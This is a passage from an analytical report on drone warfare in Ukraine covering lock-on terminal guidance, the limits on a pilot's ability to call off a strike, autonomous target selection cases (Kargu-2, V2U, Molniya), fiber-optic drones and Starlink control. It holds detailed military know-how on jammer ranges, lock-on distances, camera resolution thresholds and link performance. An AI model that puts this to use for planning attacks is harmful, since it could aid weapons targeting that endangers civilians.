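Until lock-on, the pilot can refuse by not confirming the target. After lock-on, the pilot can call off the attack only if the software accepts an order to stop and the uplink still reaches the drone. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. It also reports that lock-on distances have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometre and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 25 seconds to come within 300 metres of its target, and the pilot might still call it off in that time. The last 300 metres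 take 11 seconds, and by then an order to stop will probably not arrive. A pilot who locks on at 300 metres has no such interval and can refuse only by not confirming the target.

Some weapons do accept an order to stop. The Switchblade 600 is an American one-way attack drone that can circle for about 40 minutes while its operator looks for a target. Its maker, AeroVironment, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator abort an attack at any time and then pick the same target again or a different one. This can work only while the uplink does. Because of the long flight time, an operator who calls off an attack still has a drone, while an FPV pilot who does so at long range usually loses it. For the VGI-9, CSIS describes only small course corrections after lock-on.

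The table compares lock-on distances for a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour. The first pixel column uses the cheap wide-angle camera from the earlier FPV example. The second assumes a camera that puts eight times as many pixels across the target.

| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Pixels across a truck, cheap camera | Pixels across a truck, sharper camera | How far a person walks before impact |
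|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 s | 2.5 | 20 | 15 m |
| 500 m | 18 s | 1.5 | 12 | 25 m |
| 1 km | 36 s | 0.8 | 6 | 50 m |
| 2 km | 72 s | 0.4 | 3 | 100 m |

At 500 metres the cheap camera captures fewer than the 2 pixels needed for detection, and enlarging the picture adds none. A pilot who locks on from there needs a much better camera or someone else's identification, usually from a reconnaissance drone's crew. Even the sharper camera provides only 6 pixels at 1 kilometre, too few for recognition. Locking on from farther away keeps the drone clear of the jammer while the pilot confirms the target, but it also gives the pilot a less detailed image.

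### What can change after lock-on

A bystander may walk up to the truck during the drone's approach. The drone takes 36 seconds to fly the last kilometre, and in that time someone on foot can cover 50 metres, enough to come out of a house and reach the truck. The bystander may also have been there all along. A person half a metre wide covers a fifth as many pixels as the truck, so even the sharper camera shows them as little more than one pixel at 1 kilometre. They cover the 8 pixels needed to recognise a person only at about 150 metres, 5.5 seconds before impact, when the drone is well inside the jammer's reach. A careful pilot could therefore confirm the truck and never see the person beside it. The crew of a reconnaissance drone overhead might see the person in time, but could act only if a message could still reach the attacking drone.

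The tracker may also jump to another object. A simple tracker keeps a small image of the target and looks in each new frame for the patch that resembles it most. If the truck passes behind trees or smoke, or if a similar truck pulls alongside, the best match may be something else. More elaborate trackers also predict where the target should reappear, which helps if it does not turn while hidden. Both kinds work only from the truck's appearance and movement, without the pilot's reasons for choosing it, and a truck that covers 6 pixels at 1 kilometre looks much like any other.

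CSIS lists difficulty tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets among the technical problems that have slowed the wider use of AI. But drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, gives figures of 64 kilometres an hour and roughly 90 centimetres' precision for its module. It says the module locks on from 1 kilometre and can operate by itself up to 3 kilometres away. These figures describe how well a drone hits the object it is following, but they do not show how often that object is still the one the pilot chose.

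Finally, the target may prove to be a decoy. Where a pilot chooses the target, a plywood tank has to fool the pilot, but after lock-on the software follows it as it would a real one. How much a lost link matters then depends on the camera. With the cheap camera, the detail needed for identification arrives too late for the pilot to do much. With the sharper one it arrives 17 seconds before impact, so a pilot with a working link could notice something wrong and turn toward a real vehicle nearby, but if the link has dropped, the drone hits the decoy.

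When software picks the target, a decoy has to fool the classifier, and the evidence on how well decoys do this is contradictory. CSIS calls telling real equipment from decoys one of the most pressing problems for automatic recognition, and reports that inflatable tanks and false artillery confuse both algorithms and operators. Yet it also lists among its key findings that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It cites no test for either claim. Both could be true if the software does well against disguises its developers already have pictures of and badly against new ones. That would fit CSIS's emphasis on the need for developers to keep retraining their models on fresh battlefield data.

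The striped Russian trucks of June 2026 are further evidence of this. Bright stripes are useful only against software that has to identify targets by itself, since a person would still see a truck. A doubtful score on a striped truck is a good case for referral because a human reviewer could settle it in a second or two from a single image chip, but a drone without a link cannot send one.

### How good the hit rates are

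The best-known figures for terminal guidance come from the same CSIS study, which reports that the software raises the rate of successful attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. The figures are estimates from experienced people, some of whom sell the product, and not results from a trial that flew guided and unguided drones against the same targets.

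The study's numbers are not quite consistent. It says guidance makes success three to four times as likely, but going from 10 percent to 80 is an eightfold gain, and only the top of the old range gives a ratio near four. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so a guided drone does between 1.4 and 2.7 times as well as they do. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing skill, which would fit the report that crews learn to use the automatic modes in 30 minutes to a day. CSIS adds that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, but the same success rates imply roughly this, so it does not confirm them independently.

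It is also unclear which flights the interviewees counted. Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that never takes off, or one that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. Euromaidan Press notes the second limit for the system in the intercepted video, where a pilot has to fly the drone by hand to a suitable starting point. A success rate among drones that reached lock-on would be much higher than one among all drones launched.

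Jajcay's records allow a rough check of the claim. Of every 100 sorties by Jajcay's team, 53 reached the target and about 37 failed because of some kind of interference. Terminal guidance would have had to rescue 17 to 27 of those 37, or about half to three-quarters, to raise the 53 to between 70 and 80. That is possible if most drones were lost close to the target, with the target already in view, but not if many were lost on the way. Jajcay did not record where the losses happened, so a figure of 70 to 80 percent of all launches is believable but at the high end.

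An attack that CSIS counts as successful may also be imprecise. Operators expect the drone to arrive within what they call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit the tank or trench but not a particular part of it. Euromaidan Press reports the same limit. A pilot with a good picture can aim more precisely, which is one reason crews still value a link that lasts until impact.

Use of the software has grown quickly. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small FPV drones began to carry AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and that winged "middle strike" drones followed in 2026. Since spring 2026 the winged drones have hunted Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front.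 At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes more than two hours to fly that far. It looks for targets on roads that civilians may also use, so the quality of the last look at a target matters more than it does in a trench line.

Axe, a journalist who covers the war, argues that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. The shift to cable drones in Ukraine's National Guard suggests that the solution is less complete, because commanders would have less reason to accept a cable if software could replace the link at no loss. This evidence is only indirect, since supply and cost also influence what units fly.

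### Ukraine's position that a person decides

Ukrainian officers and companies consistently say that a person decides on each strike. CSIS found in 2025 that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override the automatic functions. In October 2026, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reported that Ukrainian soldiers said humans still make the decision to attack. The head of testing at The Fourth Law told NPR that humans select the target. CSIS also notes that Ukraine's laws and policies do not define an autonomous weapon, so the position describes what crews do rather than a legal limit.

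The position describes lock-on accurately. A pilot looked at a particular truck and chose it, and if all goes well the drone hits that truck. The claim that operators can override the software is weaker. In another passage, CSIS explains that a drone with terminal guidance locks on from beyond the jammer's range and then "proceeds without a human in the loop". Both statements can be true because the operator can override the drone while the link lasts, and crews install the software for when it drops. Once it drops, the drone still acts on the pilot's choice of target, but the pilot can no longer change it.

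Supporters can reply that soldiers have always fired weapons they cannot call back. An artillery shell takes about a minute to fly 20 kilometres, and nobody can stop it if a civilian walks into the target area. A lock-on 18 or 36 seconds before impact leaves less time for the scene to change after the decision. The realistic alternative is also often worse, since a drone left to coast may hit something else.

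The comparison with a shell is weak in one respect, though, because a tracking drone follows its target. A shell lands near the place where the gunner aimed it, and people can keep away from that place or, if they are lucky, leave it. If a truck drives into a village after the pilot confirms the strike, the drone follows it there, into surroundings the pilot did not take into account. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres during a 36-second approach. Shortening the approach reduces this problem, as does choosing targets that stand still or move through empty country. Little is likely to change in 18 seconds around a lone vehicle on an open track, so earlier review adds little risk there, but much more can change in a town.

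There are also signs that the position is changing. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, quotes the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukraine's forces were testing, in Russian-occupied Crimea, AI systems that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests were publicly known by late August 2026. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the Ukrainian Khartiia brigade described in March its drones from Swift Beat, a company of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The software helps the drones pick out a specific target from a database, lock on and complete the attack, and they can work with or without a pilot. It is unclear who confirms the target when there is no pilot.

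Drone makers have also planned for operation without a link. The Fourth Law gave CSIS a road map in which the pilot would eventually only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then fly there, attack and return in complete radio silence. ZIR described a similar goal, with drones finding and striking targets inside a set zone. Its software already recognises infantry, tanks and trucks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Recognising civilian vehicles could help a drone avoid them, but the same ability could be used to attack them.

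Both kinds of drone use a camera, a small computer and a tracker to follow the target. They differ in whether a pilot or a classifier gives the tracker its first target. This is hard to establish from the outside, because a video of a drone steering itself into a truck looks the same either way.

### Weapons that look for their own targets

Three cases make up most of the public record of weapons said to search for targets without a link to an operator. In each case, there is stronger evidence that the weapon had this ability than that it used it.

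In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, described the 2020 retreat from Tripoli of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small four-propeller attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, and stated that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

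The claim that Kargu-2 drones chose their own targets in Libya remains unproven, though many news reports took it as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. The panel described what the weapons were programmed to do, but did not identify a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, state that such a strike killed anyone, or explain how it established which mode the drones were using. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the account in June 2021, telling Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, and the denial does not settle what the hardware could do with other software.

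In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which Russian forces were flying around Sumy in the northeast. The service said the drone's main feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself using AI. It could navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian specialists could examine downed drones, which is better evidence than a manufacturer's advertising, but a service at war with Russia also has reasons to stress how dangerous Russian weapons are. What the specialists found inside the drones shows what Russian engineers were building, but not which of the drone's hits, if any, were on targets chosen by software.

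The third case is the best documented. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, aged 19, 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the findings of *The New York Times*, which spoke to Ukrainian officials and to specialists who had examined the wreckage. Operators had directed the drone toward the gas station, but it was meant to select its own target in the last stretch, and its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

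According to Meduza, investigators think no person was in control because the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three was also flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Three days earlier, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) had reported the radio expert Beskrestnov's warning that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors did not pick them up. This is good evidence that there was no link, and that nobody could therefore have called off the strike after launch.

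However, a drone that flew to a fixed point on a map using stored pictures would also need no antenna. The evidence that these drones chose their own targets comes from their code. Investigators found unencrypted data on the small commercial computers inside, including pictures of the terrain and a record of the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which carries a Norwegian news agency's report, states that the analysed drones had not exploded. Meduza points out that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is reasonable to infer that drones from the same waves of attacks ran the same software, but the crash into a building cannot show whether the drone that killed the three people had already selected a tank.

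The specialists quoted in the reports had fewer doubts. Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented instance in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. In March 2025 CSIS had written that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe the deaths were the first Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. All four reports rely on the same newspaper investigation, so they do not confirm one another. Together, the antennas, the radio silence and the code make it likely that the software was choosing the final target, and the case is much stronger than the one from Libya.

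### What is left for a person to review

With lock-on, a person reviews a picture of a specific flagged target, such as a truck on a track. The picture may be poor and the person's decision may be half a minute old at impact, but the person reviewed the object that the drone went on to attack. When a weapon looks for its own target, the person approves the launch before the software has found anything. The person can approve an area, a period of time and a list of object types, and can choose these carefully or carelessly, but cannot judge a particular truck.

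When software selects the target after the link drops, the risk to civilians depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a hypothetical classifier accepts 90 percent of the military trucks it sees and mistakenly accepts 2 percent of the civilian vehicles. On a road with one military truck and 20 civilian vehicles, it would accept on average 0.9 military trucks and 0.4 civilian vehicles, so about 31 percent of the accepted vehicles would be civilian. With 100 civilian vehicles, the share would be 69 percent. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases. Only the traffic differs, and the person who approved the launch an hour earlier could not have counted it. Traffic matters less with lock-on, because a pilot has already picked out one vehicle.

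The search drones described at the beginning could alert an operator to a middling score. A weapon that has lost its link cannot, so its designers must decide before launch whether such a score means attack or fly on. A strict setting spares more civilian vehicles but lets more military trucks go. Venkat and Anjali's rescue drones could run at a setting that produced dozens of false detections a minute, because an operator needed only a glance to check each one. The same setting would be indefensible on an armed drone with no reviewer.

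Better software would reduce these errors, and in some conditions it may make fewer than a tired pilot with a failing video feed. That is the best argument for weapons that choose their own targets, and it should be tested on the kinds of roads and towns where the weapons would fly. But even a very good classifier only identifies an object, such as a propane tank, while a human reviewer also judges whether to attack it. In Zaporizhzhia, somebody had decided before the drone took off to attack a propane tank at a city gas station, where people come and go all day. A working link would have let that person reconsider with the customers in view.

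## Fiber-optic drones

A fiber-optic drone avoids jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable, so it doesn't need to remove the pilot from the last part of the flight as terminal guidance does. It is usually an FPV drone with a spool of glass fiber, thinner than fishing line, beneath its frame. The fiber unwinds as the drone flies and stays connected to the pilot's control station. Braszko (2025) explains in *Fiber Optic Drones*, an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, that the fiber carries both the video and the pilot's commands.

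### Why a jammer cannot reach the link

A converter on the drone turns the camera's signal into pulses of light, and another at the pilot's end turns the light back into a picture. Commands go the other way through the same fiber. Neither receiver has an antenna for a jammer's energy to enter, so the jamming term J in Shannon's formula is zero no matter how close the jammer is to the target.

Distance also matters much less than it does for radio. Ordinary telecom fiber loses about 5 to 8 percent of the light in each kilometre, so between a fifth and two-fifths of it still arrives after 20 kilometres. A radio signal in open air is 400 times weaker at 20 kilometres than at one. Trees and hills that would block a descending drone's radio signal do not interrupt the light, because the fiber carries it around them. Light crosses 20 kilometres of fiber in about a ten-thousandth of a second, and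 the link sends a full frame too quickly for a reviewer to notice a delay.

The drone carries the spool and lays out cable as it flies, so it can travel among trees without dragging kilometres of fiber across the ground. In RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War*, the Ukrainian radio expert Beskrestnov says that Ukrainian troops used to travel forest roads safely because the forest blocked radio signals. Fiber-optic drones can follow them into the forest.

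A cable also fails more abruptly than a radio link. The pilot has everything until the fiber breaks and nothing afterwards.

### What the pilot can see and refuse

With the cheap wide-angle camera from the earlier examples, a pilot can first identify the type of truck about two seconds before impact. A radio pilot has often lost the video by then, but a fiber pilot still has a clear picture and can act on it.

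Turning away takes time, however. Suppose the pilot needs a second to notice something wrong and react, and the drone can then accelerate sideways at 1 g. It moves about 5 metres in the next second, which is enough to miss a truck. The last real chance to refuse therefore comes about two seconds before impact, and later video is useless for review.

The cheap camera shows a truck's type just in time, but it shows a person far too late. A camera with eight times the detail puts 13 pixels across a person at 94 metres, which is 3.4 seconds away at 100 kilometres an hour. That leaves the pilot more than a second to decide. The cable makes a better camera worth fitting because it can carry everything the camera records.

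A pilot can also look from much closer with a fiber-optic drone. Bohdan, a drone operator in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, says in Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine's drone weakness* that fixed-wing reconnaissance drones usually see the ground from 500 or 600 metres up, while a fiber drone can film from half a metre. Braszko says the clearer picture makes inflatable decoys easier to recognize. Neither cites a test, but a close view does show the small features that distinguish real equipment from copies.

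A pilot who doubts a target would often like to fly around it and look from another side, but Braszko warns that fibers break more easily when drones circle objects. Braszko also warns that no drone can reel its cable back in.

Landing a fiber-optic drone leaves more time for careful review than any other arrangement the war in Ukraine has produced. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers in early 2026, describes a Russian model, the Knyaz Vandal, that often sits on the ground in ambush. Rising ground would block the signal of a radio drone that had landed, but a fiber drone keeps sending pictures. Its pilot may have minutes to study a passing vehicle or ask a commander about it, while the pilot of an approaching drone has seconds.

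A clear picture does not guarantee that pilots will review a target before striking. Russian fiber-optic drones began flying into the city of Kostiantynivka in April 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), and the strike videos that followed showed hits on both civilian and military vehicles. Both armies publish videos of their hits but not of the attacks their pilots broke off, so nobody can say how often a clear picture has led a pilot to turn away. American policy on autonomous weapons does not cover munitions that an operator steers by wire.

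### From Kursk to the rest of the front

In 2023 both sides hoped that AI would solve the jamming problem. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian engineers turned to fiber because autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on the drone. So they chose the cable partly to keep a person steering the drone.

*Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025) dates Russia's first use of fiber-optic drones to spring 2024. Large-scale use began that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) notes that those troops depended on a single supply route from Sumy to the town of Sudzha. Russian pilots could watch it continuously. Sutea estimates that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did. Ukraine withdrew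 in March 2025.

It is harder to say how much of that was due to fiber. A force that relies on one road is vulnerable to every kind of drone and gun. Sutea also shows that an outsized share of Russian fiber strikes took place in Kursk, but the evidence is videos that Russian war bloggers chose to post. Testimony from people who were there is more persuasive. A Ukrainian medic told the Kyiv Independent that fiber drones watched all the routes and that supply "just collapsed".

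Satellite data show a wider change that fits these accounts. In *ON 'FIRMS' Ground*, Durfee measured the distance from the front line to satellite-detected fires that a model had classed as war-related. The median distance rose from 12.3 kilometres in May to September 2024 to 19 kilometres in the same months of 2025. Durfee does not claim that fiber-optic drones caused the change, since the data do not show which weapon started each fire.

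Ukraine was slower to adopt the cable. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, who commands the K-2 drone regiment, estimated that one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using it effectively. Two months later the drone commander of the Azov brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, told Altman that fiber drones made up less than 5 percent of the unit's drones because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months.

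According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence later reported that the country's armed forces received 374,000 fiber drones in 2025 through Defense Procurement Agency contracts. The count leaves out drones that volunteers donated or units bought with their own money. It equals about 16 percent of the 2.4 million drones that Ukraine would have used that year at Molloy's average of 200,000 a month. Serhii Melnyk, of the military's 69th centre, gave Ukrainska Pravda a similar estimate in early 2026, saying fiber drones were no more than 15 percent of all drones along the whole front.

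By April 2026, the ministry added, deliveries had reached more than 92 percent of the 2025 total, or about 344,000 drones. In the headline, these are new deliveries made in under four months, which would be nearly three times the average monthly pace of 2025. The ministry's wording could also mean that 92 percent of the 2025 order had arrived by then. The headline's reading is more likely, because the ministry describes the 374,000 as already received in the same statement.

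By September 2026, fiber drones had risen from about a fifth to 70 percent of the drones used by the National Guard. That force includes Azov and Khartiia, two of the better-equipped formations, so the figure probably overstates the share elsewhere. DroneXL (2026) reported that Dimko Zhluktenko, who serves in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, wrote in May 2026 that fiber drones were in use "not as much as it used to be". Both statements can be true, because units differ in money and supply, and fiber prices had just jumped when Zhluktenko was writing.

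### Broken fibers and success rates

*Fiber-Optic Drones*, a page by the National Guard's Typhoon (Taifun) drone unit, lists breakage and snagging first among the technology's problems. A drone can cut its own fiber with a propeller, and other drones can sever it by crossing its path. Spools can also be defective when they leave the factory. A spool maker told Ukrainska Pravda that a kink, an uneven layer or too much tension during winding ruins the spool, and front-line crews described batches that proved defective after soldiers had carried them forward under fire.

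Nobody has published a separate breakage rate. Azov's drone commander and Oleksii Babenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, have estimated how many of the drones reach their targets, but those estimates combine breaks with pilot error, defects and losses to gunfire. Babenko gave his figures in Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*.

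| Source of estimate | Drones | Share reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Azov commander, May 2025 | Fiber, in working order at launch | about 50% or more |
| Azov commander, May 2025 | Radio-controlled | as low as 30% |
| Babenko | Ukrainian fiber, 10 km spool | up to 50% |
| Babenko | Ukrainian fiber, up to 15 km | 10–30% |
| Babenko | Russian fiber, up to 20 km | 80% |

The Russian figure comes from radio conversations that Ukrainian forces intercepted, and Babenko cited it while criticising rival Ukrainian manufacturers. The Azov commander counted only drones in working order. Still, both men say that about half of Ukraine's fiber drones reached their targets over short distances. Of the radio drones flown by Jajcay's team, 53 percent reached the target, so in 2025 Ukrainian fiber drones were clearly better than radio drones only where jamming was worse than in Jajcay's sector or where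 trees and hills blocked the radio signal.

If each kilometre carried the same risk of failure, a drone with a 50 percent chance of covering 10 kilometres would have a 35 percent chance of covering 15. Babenko's estimate for 15 kilometres is lower, at 10 to 30 percent, which suggests that longer spools caused additional problems. Ukrainian crews have improved since then. In early 2026 Ukrainska Pravda gave 15 to 25 kilometres as the typical working range, although some soldiers still complained of a shortage of drones that worked reliably at 15 to 20.

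A basic fiber-optic drone has no software to choose another target if its cable breaks. For a person reviewing targets, losing the drone this way is less troubling than having it continue on its own. But the drone comes down short of its target, sometimes with its explosive charge still attached.

### Weight, price and supply

A spool can weigh more than a kilogram, so the drone needs a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery. The Kyiv Independent reports that this makes it slower, less agile and easier to shoot down than an ordinary FPV drone. It also carries a smaller charge for its size. Long cables make the drone harder to fly because wind and air resistance pull on the trailing fiber, an effect Braszko compares to sailing.

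Pilots need extra training to fly fiber-optic drones, and Ukraine was already short of pilots. The Typhoon analyst told Gosselin-Malo that it takes at least three months to train someone without experience to beginner's level. Control stations also worked with only one maker's drones, so some crews carried three to five stations until the ministry introduced a universal one in 2026.

The pilot also has to be at the other end of the cable, within reach of enemy weapons. A team commander in Ukraine's Achilles regiment told the Kyiv Independent that sunlight on the fibers can reveal where a drone took off. The human reviewer is therefore a soldier working under threat near the front.

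Price became the main constraint on fiber-optic drones in 2026. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that fiber rose from about $4 or $5 per kilometre to $20, and sometimes $30. Zhluktenko's unit used to pay $300 for a 50-kilometre spool and by May was paying $2,500. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* cited a developer at the Ukrainian company BlueBird Tech who described price increases of up to ten times. Ukraine's defence ministry responded by letting manufacturers adjust contract prices to the cost of fiber, which kept deliveries going but made them more expensive.

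The war accounts for part of the demand for optical fiber. Militarnyi puts Russia's consumption in 2025 at nearly 60 million kilometres, or 10.5 percent of world production, up from no more than 1 percent before. If each of Ukraine's 374,000 state-bought drones carried 20 kilometres, they used about 7.5 million kilometres, an eighth of Russia's total. Data centers compete for the same kind of fiber. According to the American Ceramic Society, they took less than 5 percent of world fiber in 2024 and will probably take 30 percent by 2027. The society also reports that large Chinese manufacturers have orders booked into early 2027.

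The *Financial Times*, as summarised by the Russian state outlet Vesti in November 2026, forecasts that drone makers' demand for fiber will reach 146 million kilometres by the end of the year, 155 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 57 million kilometres for all drone makers in 2025, slightly less than Militarnyi gives for Russia alone, so the totals are rough, but both sources show demand rising. China makes more than 60 percent of the world's fiber and sells it to both sides, so the pilots' clear video depends on Chinese export decisions.

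### Radio backups and relays

A second link can take over when the fiber breaks. In March 2026 the Ukrainian member of parliament and platoon commander Tetyana Chornovol presented a drone with both fiber and radio control, which an engineer in her platoon had built for about $60 more than a plain fiber drone. DroneXL (2026), reporting on the test, noted that long flights regularly snap fibers. An August 2025 Euromaidan Press article on Russian cable drones stated that most systems combined the two links, but that passage is about ground robots that launch drones. The news coverage of Chornovol's drone suggests that the combination was uncommon on FPVs.

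The backup radio link is most useful when the cable breaks far from the target, because the pilot can then fly on or bring the drone down somewhere harmless. Near the target, jamming and trees interfere with it as they would with any other radio link. A pilot who switches to it during the final approach gets the poor picture that the cable was meant to replace, and must decide immediately whether it is good enough to attack on.

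A fiber-optic drone can also relay the control link to other drones. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Kremlin-linked blogger's claim that Russian developers had built a fiber-optic repeater drone that several attack drones can connect to, with a reach of 50 to 60 kilometres. Another blogger described an unmanned boat that trails its cable along the seabed and relays signals to radio-controlled FPV drones. Both claims come from interested parties, and no independent source has confirmed either system's use in combat.

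The idea is sound in principle because the cable covers the long stretch and leaves only a short wireless link to the attack drones. One fiber can carry dozens of video feeds at 4 Mbit/s each, so capacity would not limit the number of drones. But if that fiber breaks, every drone that depends on it loses contact with its pilot at the same moment.

### Which machines a cable suits

For a drone on a one-way flight of 10 or 20 kilometres with a pilot watching the whole way, a fiber-optic cable solves the link problem about as well as anything can. *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of 'cutting-edge' weapons*, a commentary from the University of Georgia, argues that the return to cables casts doubt on the AI-powered forces that military planners want to build, because those forces also depend on secure links to human commanders. The warning is fair for drones that need a pilot all the time,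 but weaker for machines that need a person only occasionally.

If every drone in a group of 100 needs its own pilot, the group needs 100 trained people, with or without fiber-optic cable. A Russian defence-industry source told the state news agency TASS in 2025 that new software let one operator switch between several FPV drones while the others cruised by themselves. If software did all the flying and each drone sent one case for review, a reviewer who took eight seconds per case could get through all 100 in a little over 13 minutes, provided the cases arrived evenly spaced. If each drone flew 20 kilometres, the group would still trail 2,000 kilometres of fiber, worth about $40,000 at $20 per kilometre, and any drone that crossed another's path could cut its fiber.

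Most of the cable's capacity would go unused if it carried only referrals. A 20-kilometre flight at 100 kilometres an hour lasts 12 minutes, and continuous video at 4 Mbit/s over that time takes about 2.9 billion bits. One referral with an image chip takes about 16,000 bits, or 1/180,000 as much. Where a slow radio message can get through, it can deliver the same referral without the weight and cost of the cable.

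A machine that stays in one place is a better candidate for fiber, even if it seldom needs a person. A ground sensor, or a drone that has landed beside a road, can stay connected to the same fiber for hours, and its radio signal would be weak at ground level anyway. Software could watch the road and alert a reviewer only when a vehicle appears. The reviewer could then call up a sharp picture and, if the vehicle is parked or slow, would have time to study it.

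Range is a harder limit. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres in recorded use. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found 100-kilometre reels on sale in Russia, though their sale doesn't show that a drone has flown that far. If a 20-kilometre spool weighs a little over a kilogram, 100 kilometres of fiber would weigh more than five, which few small drones could lift along with a warhead. Longer fibers are also more likely to break. If the risk per kilometre stays constant, drones that reach their targets 80 percent of the time at 20 kilometres would do so 57 percent of the time at 50 and 33 percent at 100.

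Russia has tried to extend the range of fiber-optic drones by using winged models, which need less power than quadcopters to stay in the air. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russian forces stepped up their use of fiber-optic Molniyas, the same cheap model that flew over Zaporizhzhia without any link. Beskrestnov had warned a year earlier that the cable would shorten the Molniya's range and shrink its warhead. Ukraine's middle-strike drones fly up to 240 kilometres behind the front, much farther than any fiber reel on the market can reach.

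Babenko, whose company sells FPV drones, now doubts that longer reels make sense even at distances a cable can cover. He calculated in 2026 that the fiber for a 35-kilometre flight cost about $700, while a Starlink satellite terminal cost about $420. With Starlink, the pilot also doesn't have to be at the other end of a cable. "You could even fly it from a café in Kyiv," he said.

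## Strike drones guided over Starlink

Babenko prefers a Starlink terminal, which connects a drone to its pilot through satellites, to a long reel of fiber. The American company SpaceX operates Starlink as an internet service for homes, ships and armies. By 2026 Ukrainian forces were using it to fly many of their mid-range strike drones, which attack fuel depots, command posts and supply convoys well behind the front. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) describes drones that crews control over tens or hundreds of kilometres and that carry warheads of up to 100 kilograms. According to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026), pilots use Starshield, the military version of the service, for strikes up to 125 miles (200 kilometres) from the front line. That is four times the length of the longest fiber cable in recorded use.

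### Live video from 200 kilometres away

Over long distances, the curve of the Earth blocks an ordinary radio link. If the operator's antenna stands 10 metres high, a drone 200 kilometres away has to fly about 2 kilometres up to stay in view, and at that height radar can detect it from far away. A drone with a Starlink terminal needs only a clear view of the sky, so it can fly low, and hills between it and the operator do not block the link.

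The terminal sends the video to a satellite about 500 kilometres overhead. The satellite passes it to a ground station, and the internet carries it to the pilot, whose commands return by the same route. The video still counts as downlink traffic, even though it first travels up to the satellite.

Starlink's satellites orbit low enough that a radio signal travels up and back down, a distance of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, in 3 to 7 milliseconds, compared with a quarter of a second through the geostationary satellites that serve large American drones. Most of Starlink's delay comes from the network and from compressing the video. Published tests of stationary civilian terminals typically find a round trip of 25 to 60 milliseconds and a sending rate of 10 to 20 Mbit/s. The sending rate is two to five times what 3GPP specifies for flying a drone out of sight, and the round trip is well inside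 its latency limit. A small terminal on a drone that banks and turns probably does worse.

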